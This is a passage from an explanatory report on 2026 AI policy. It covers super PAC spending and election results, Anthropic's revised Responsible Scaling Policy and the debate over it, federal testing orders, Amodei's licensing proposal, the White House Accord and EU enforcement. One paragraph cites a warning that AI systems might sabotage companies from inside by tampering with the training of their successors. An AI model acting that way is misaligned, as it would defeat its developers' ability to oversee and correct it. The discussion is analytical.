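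Elsewhere, 25 of the 28 candidates the group backed had won their primaries by early July, one had lost, and two were still waiting for theirs. But Kovacevich points out that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who usually win. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that most of the advertising did not discuss AI, so even the real victories are weak evidence of what voters think of regulation.

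### The general election

The AI networks became cautious after New York. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger over data centres and jobs. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

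Some of its donors also had doubts. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*). In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. Transformer's tracker gives $72.3 million. Among candidates in the November election, Leading the Future spent the most in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Federal records show that the network spent $3.2 million supporting Graham, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto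 and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts AI money for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls South Carolina the only competitive race the group took part in. Gage counts three, adding House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and the group lost all of them. The counts differ partly because the $509,000 the group spent on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina went to her primary.

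Party seems to explain these losses much better than the source of the money does, so they are weak evidence that voters were rejecting the AI industry. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night and won Senate races in Kansas and Texas, and a Republican in a close race was likely to lose whoever paid for the advertisements. The Republicans Public First backed mostly lost, as Leading the Future's did, while its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and takes over Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. In one Florida district the industry's candidate was the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat a Republican Public First had supported.

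It is also unclear how much voters were thinking about AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but earlier in the year the polling firm Blue Rose Research had found that AI ranked 29th among 39 issues. Hashim thinks AI did not decide most votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, but people who object to data centres over noise and electricity bills are not necessarily asking for a law on catastrophic risk.

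### Failure or deterrence

The campaign has so far failed by its own stated aim, since there is no national framework, and the network lost wherever the outcome was in serious doubt. Election results may be a poor measure of its influence, however, because they don't show when a politician drops a bill for fear of attack advertisements, which the super PAC then never has to run. Kovacevich says such groups are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians", and the signal from Leading the Future is that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

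The most plausible case of Leading the Future's threats swaying a governor is Hochul's weakening of the RAISE Act, which Transformer reported in the same week as Trump's executive order. The super PAC was then four months old and had a lot of money, and Hochul was about to run for re-election. But governors evidently preferred milder laws even without its threats. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year before the super PAC existed, and SB 53 already had no ban on releasing dangerous models before the group launched.

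Several other politicians ignored the signal and did well. Fiefia denounced AI super PAC money throughout his campaign and won his June race for the Utah Senate. In Illinois, AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" in the March primaries (Fortune, 2026), and SB 315 still passed almost unanimously. The Bores race also showed that a candidate attacked by one AI network can attract twice as much money from another.

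All of these examples involve transparency laws or similar measures, which Leading the Future says it can accept. It targeted Bores because he wanted more than that. If the money frightened any legislators, it was probably those considering a law that could stop a release. A plan that relies on regulation needs that kind of law. Nobody has yet interviewed enough legislators to find out whether the money had this effect.

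The threat is probably weaker now. White argues that the crypto super PACs got much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them, which has less basis since Brown won back a Senate seat against $64 million of crypto money. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI groups less too, and thinks a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models has become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) are more guarded in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, because the new majority includes many kinds of Democrats who agree on little.

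Leading the Future calls its work a "multi-cycle effort" and is already looking to 2028. Its main donors could easily replace everything it spent this year. If Congress takes up binding rules, the group's task also becomes easier, because it would be defending the status quo instead of trying to change it.

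## Anthropic's change of plan and what governments did in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central implied promise of its 2023 policy, that it would stop on its own if it could not make its models acceptably safe. One of its stated reasons was that governments had been slow to act. The nine months since then offer some evidence on whether it was right to doubt that governments would act.

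### What version 3.0 changed

Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removes the language that implied a pause. The policy instead has a table with two lists of safeguards for each dangerous ability. The first list contains the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do. The second contains those it thinks every developer would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic does not promise to adopt on its own.

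The two lists are similar for models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, because Anthropic already has most of the protections in place. They differ much more for models that could do the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic's test for these is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Every developer of such a model should be able to make a strong case that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, use AI to scan its development logs for threats, test its models' behaviour more systematically and publish the results with outside review, but these steps would not guarantee that a model was safe.

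Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. It will delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk from such models and it needs more time to match their safety. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when a safety plan most needs regulation. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

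If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because its rivals' models are dangerous too, it has to explain this in a Risk Report, a public assessment that it now issues every three to six months. The report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm the public as much as a pause would.

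### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic blamed a combination of three problems. Its evidence of danger was ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the results do not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question. The safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to build. In a report Anthropic cites, RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

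The remaining problem was political. Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussions of safety "have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". It did not blame any company or lobby for this. It counted the laws in California and New York among the successes of its own old policy.

Karnofsky (2026) gives politics less weight in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that the poor prospects for sufficient regulation were old news and that he mainly wanted to fix flaws in the policy's design. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its most advanced models from state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought they might well build such models within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without a pause, perhaps of several years. That put enormous pressure on the company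 to conclude that its models fell below the threshold for requiring those protections. Karnofsky doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable judgment, but says he felt the pressure.

The dates support his account. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before the House voted to suspend state AI laws and six months before the super PAC Leading the Future launched, so the super PAC cannot have started the rewrite. Industry opposition may still have contributed to the pessimism, since Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047.

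Other Anthropic employees put more stress on politics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Sam Bowman, a researcher there, as saying that the company had misjudged what the policy and coordination environment would be like by now. Drake Thomas, a colleague, said the old commitments never became law partly because political will had changed, but also because other companies had adopted the idea only in part and nobody could define sensible thresholds years in advance. A friendlier Congress would not have solved the threshold problem, so Anthropic would probably have had to rewrite much of the policy anyway.

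### What people concluded

Karnofsky concludes that a company should drop promises it will not keep and do whatever it feasibly can. He thinks some rivals are close enough behind Anthropic to treat a pause by the company as an opportunity, and that a pause in the present climate would make it look deluded. He accepts that a pause might be right in future but doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances now. He still hopes for regulation, and expects lawmakers to find it much easier to require things that companies already do. A safety practice that places little burden on companies could therefore spread through the industry and then become law, but pausing is so burdensome that it is unlikely ever to become a common practice that lawmakers can copy.

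Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. "If-then commitments are dead," he wrote, referring to promises to slow down once a model passes some threshold. He wants advocates to push for laws that slow development immediately, such as limits on the computing power companies may use to train a model. He estimated that about 60 percent of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into the conditional approach, though others in the discussion thought this was too high. Habryka thinks lawmakers have shown more appetite for direct regulation. Karnofsky replied that he had seen roughly no appetite for limiting training runs, and that weak political will was an even bigger problem for people who want a pause now.

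Events so far support Karnofsky's position more than Habryka's. The three state laws all require safety policies of the kind that Anthropic pioneered. Even the bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act depended on how risky a model was. Habryka could fairly answer that the campaign for direct limits has had much less time and money, and he did say that support for it would take a while to build.

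Others concluded that company policies deserve little trust. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic was right to abandon a promise it was not going to keep and gives it credit for saying so in advance. But people had relied on the promise. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, had scolded a critic for missing its "very clear" conditions for a pause. Mowshowitz now reads the company's new commitments as statements of intent. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who says that AI companies promise expensive safety measures for later and then renege "as soon as the bill comes due". If Yudkowsky is right, a plan that counts on regulation can fail without any lobbying, because the company will not do its own part.

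Hubinger came closest to the critics' argument. In the LessWrong discussion he wrote that the case for these policies had always depended heavily on their turning into regulation, which was "now extremely unlikely to happen", and that people should put less weight on them. He did not say who was to blame. Karnofsky, Habryka and Hubinger were arguing about political will, and none of the arguments above depends on the actions of Andreessen Horowitz, Meta or Leading the Future. Attributing the lack of political will to organised opponents is a further inference.

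I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected to treating political will as something companies can't influence. McInnis thinks frontier developers have a duty to create it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. This is a good objection, because a respected developer makes strict regulation a little less likely by calling it unrealistic.

### The federal response to Mythos

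Events soon tested Hubinger's forecast. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier AI could be a serious cybersecurity threat, and the Trump administration, which had shown little interest in AI safety, began to want access to new models before their release. On 2 June the president signed an executive order on such access. Claims Journal's *Trump Administration to Ask AI Firms to Voluntarily Submit Models* (2026) reports that several departments were to seek agreements with developers to let the government test a model for up to 30 days before anyone outside government received it.

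The order does not bind companies. It creates no licence, permit or mandatory clearance, so a developer can decline the test or release the model despite a bad result (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) calls it "light-touch". Before the order, the federal testing centre CAISI had voluntary agreements with major developers to check unreleased models for national security risks, under a process that began in the Biden administration (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

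PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes an earlier draft of the order that went further, with a 90-day review period. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. According to Mitchell, he reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. This may be the best example from 2026 of industry figures weakening a federal safety measure, but the evidence for their influence is thin, consisting of reports about phone calls and a consultant's account of "industry pushback".

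In June, the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Unlike the executive order, this ban was binding on a company, and it shows that the executive branch can restrict a model without waiting for Congress. But a ban on foreign users does not stop the developer from building a dangerous model or running it domestically.

The administration also opposed a state AI law in court. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. This happened in the same period that developers were getting requests for voluntary tests.

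### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the executive order but asked for much more. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws. Amodei gives two reasons for that caution in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Transparency laws were also all that seemed politically possible. He now thinks that Mythos has proved the risks are real, and that policy is at least a year behind the technology.

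Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Any AI system above a threshold of computing power would have to pass tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the system's release. Amodei would limit this power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism, which is a danger when officials can decide which companies' products reach the market. He also wants security standards for model weights and prompt reports of serious incidents.

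Such a law would bind every frontier developer and could stop a dangerous release. It resembles SB 1047, except that under the California bill the developer would have judged the risk first and answered to the attorney general later. Amodei writes about blocking deployment, so the power he proposes might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Yet Anthropic's policy warns that the danger of sabotage by AI systems will probably appear first inside AI companies, where models could tamper with the training of their successors.

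The proposal also partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic was not pushing for regulation as hard as its own logic required. Anthropic published draft legislation alongside the essay and promised substantial money to support it. But Congress has not passed anything like it, and Anthropic's involvement may not persuade everyone, since LeCun and Sacks had already accused the company of seeking regulatory capture.

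### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an agreement on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no deadlines at first. On 3 December, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force that by the end of the month each would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

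On paper, the outside audits are an advance, because no state law requires them before 2028. Six of the largest AI companies have now promised to hire auditors within weeks, including Meta, which had fought SB 1047 and paid for super PACs. Meta may have found the agreement acceptable because it is voluntary and companies can leave it. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

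So the Accord does not bind the companies, and the published accounts describe no power for an auditor or the government to hold back a model. An auditor could still warn a board, and a public warning would embarrass a company that ignored it. The Accord may also become binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it so. If that happened, it would be the best example so far of Karnofsky's theory that lawmakers copy what companies already do.

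### European enforcement

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules for anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can inspect models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

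The EU also has a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, which is quite close to the promise Anthropic dropped from its policy. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta still has to show that it meets the same legal obligations in some other way. Its refusal suggests that it objects more to commitments backed by a regulator than to audits themselves.

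European law therefore binds companies and could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it could not stop an American company from training the model or selling it elsewhere. A company might add safeguards everywhere to avoid losing European customers, but one in a close race with competitors could also release the model at home first and deal with European regulators later.

### The next Congress

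Congress would most likely have to pass any law that could stop an American developer from releasing a model. Such a law has become more likely since Hubinger called regulation extremely unlikely, because Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes. If what Baumgartner and colleagues found about White House influence still holds, the president's position probably matters more than the lobbies do. So far he has preferred voluntary measures, and he even delayed one of those. Still, the White House is considering making its own Accord binding, so it has not ruled out regulation.

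Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have created a national framework and temporarily overridden some state AI laws. If Congress paired weak federal duties with broad preemption of state laws, developers might have fewer obligations than they do now.

Time is also short. In February, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching their highest capability thresholds by early 2028. Illinois left almost 18 months between signing its law and the start of audits. If Congress passed a law in mid-2027 with the same delay, its main safeguards would begin around the end of 2028.
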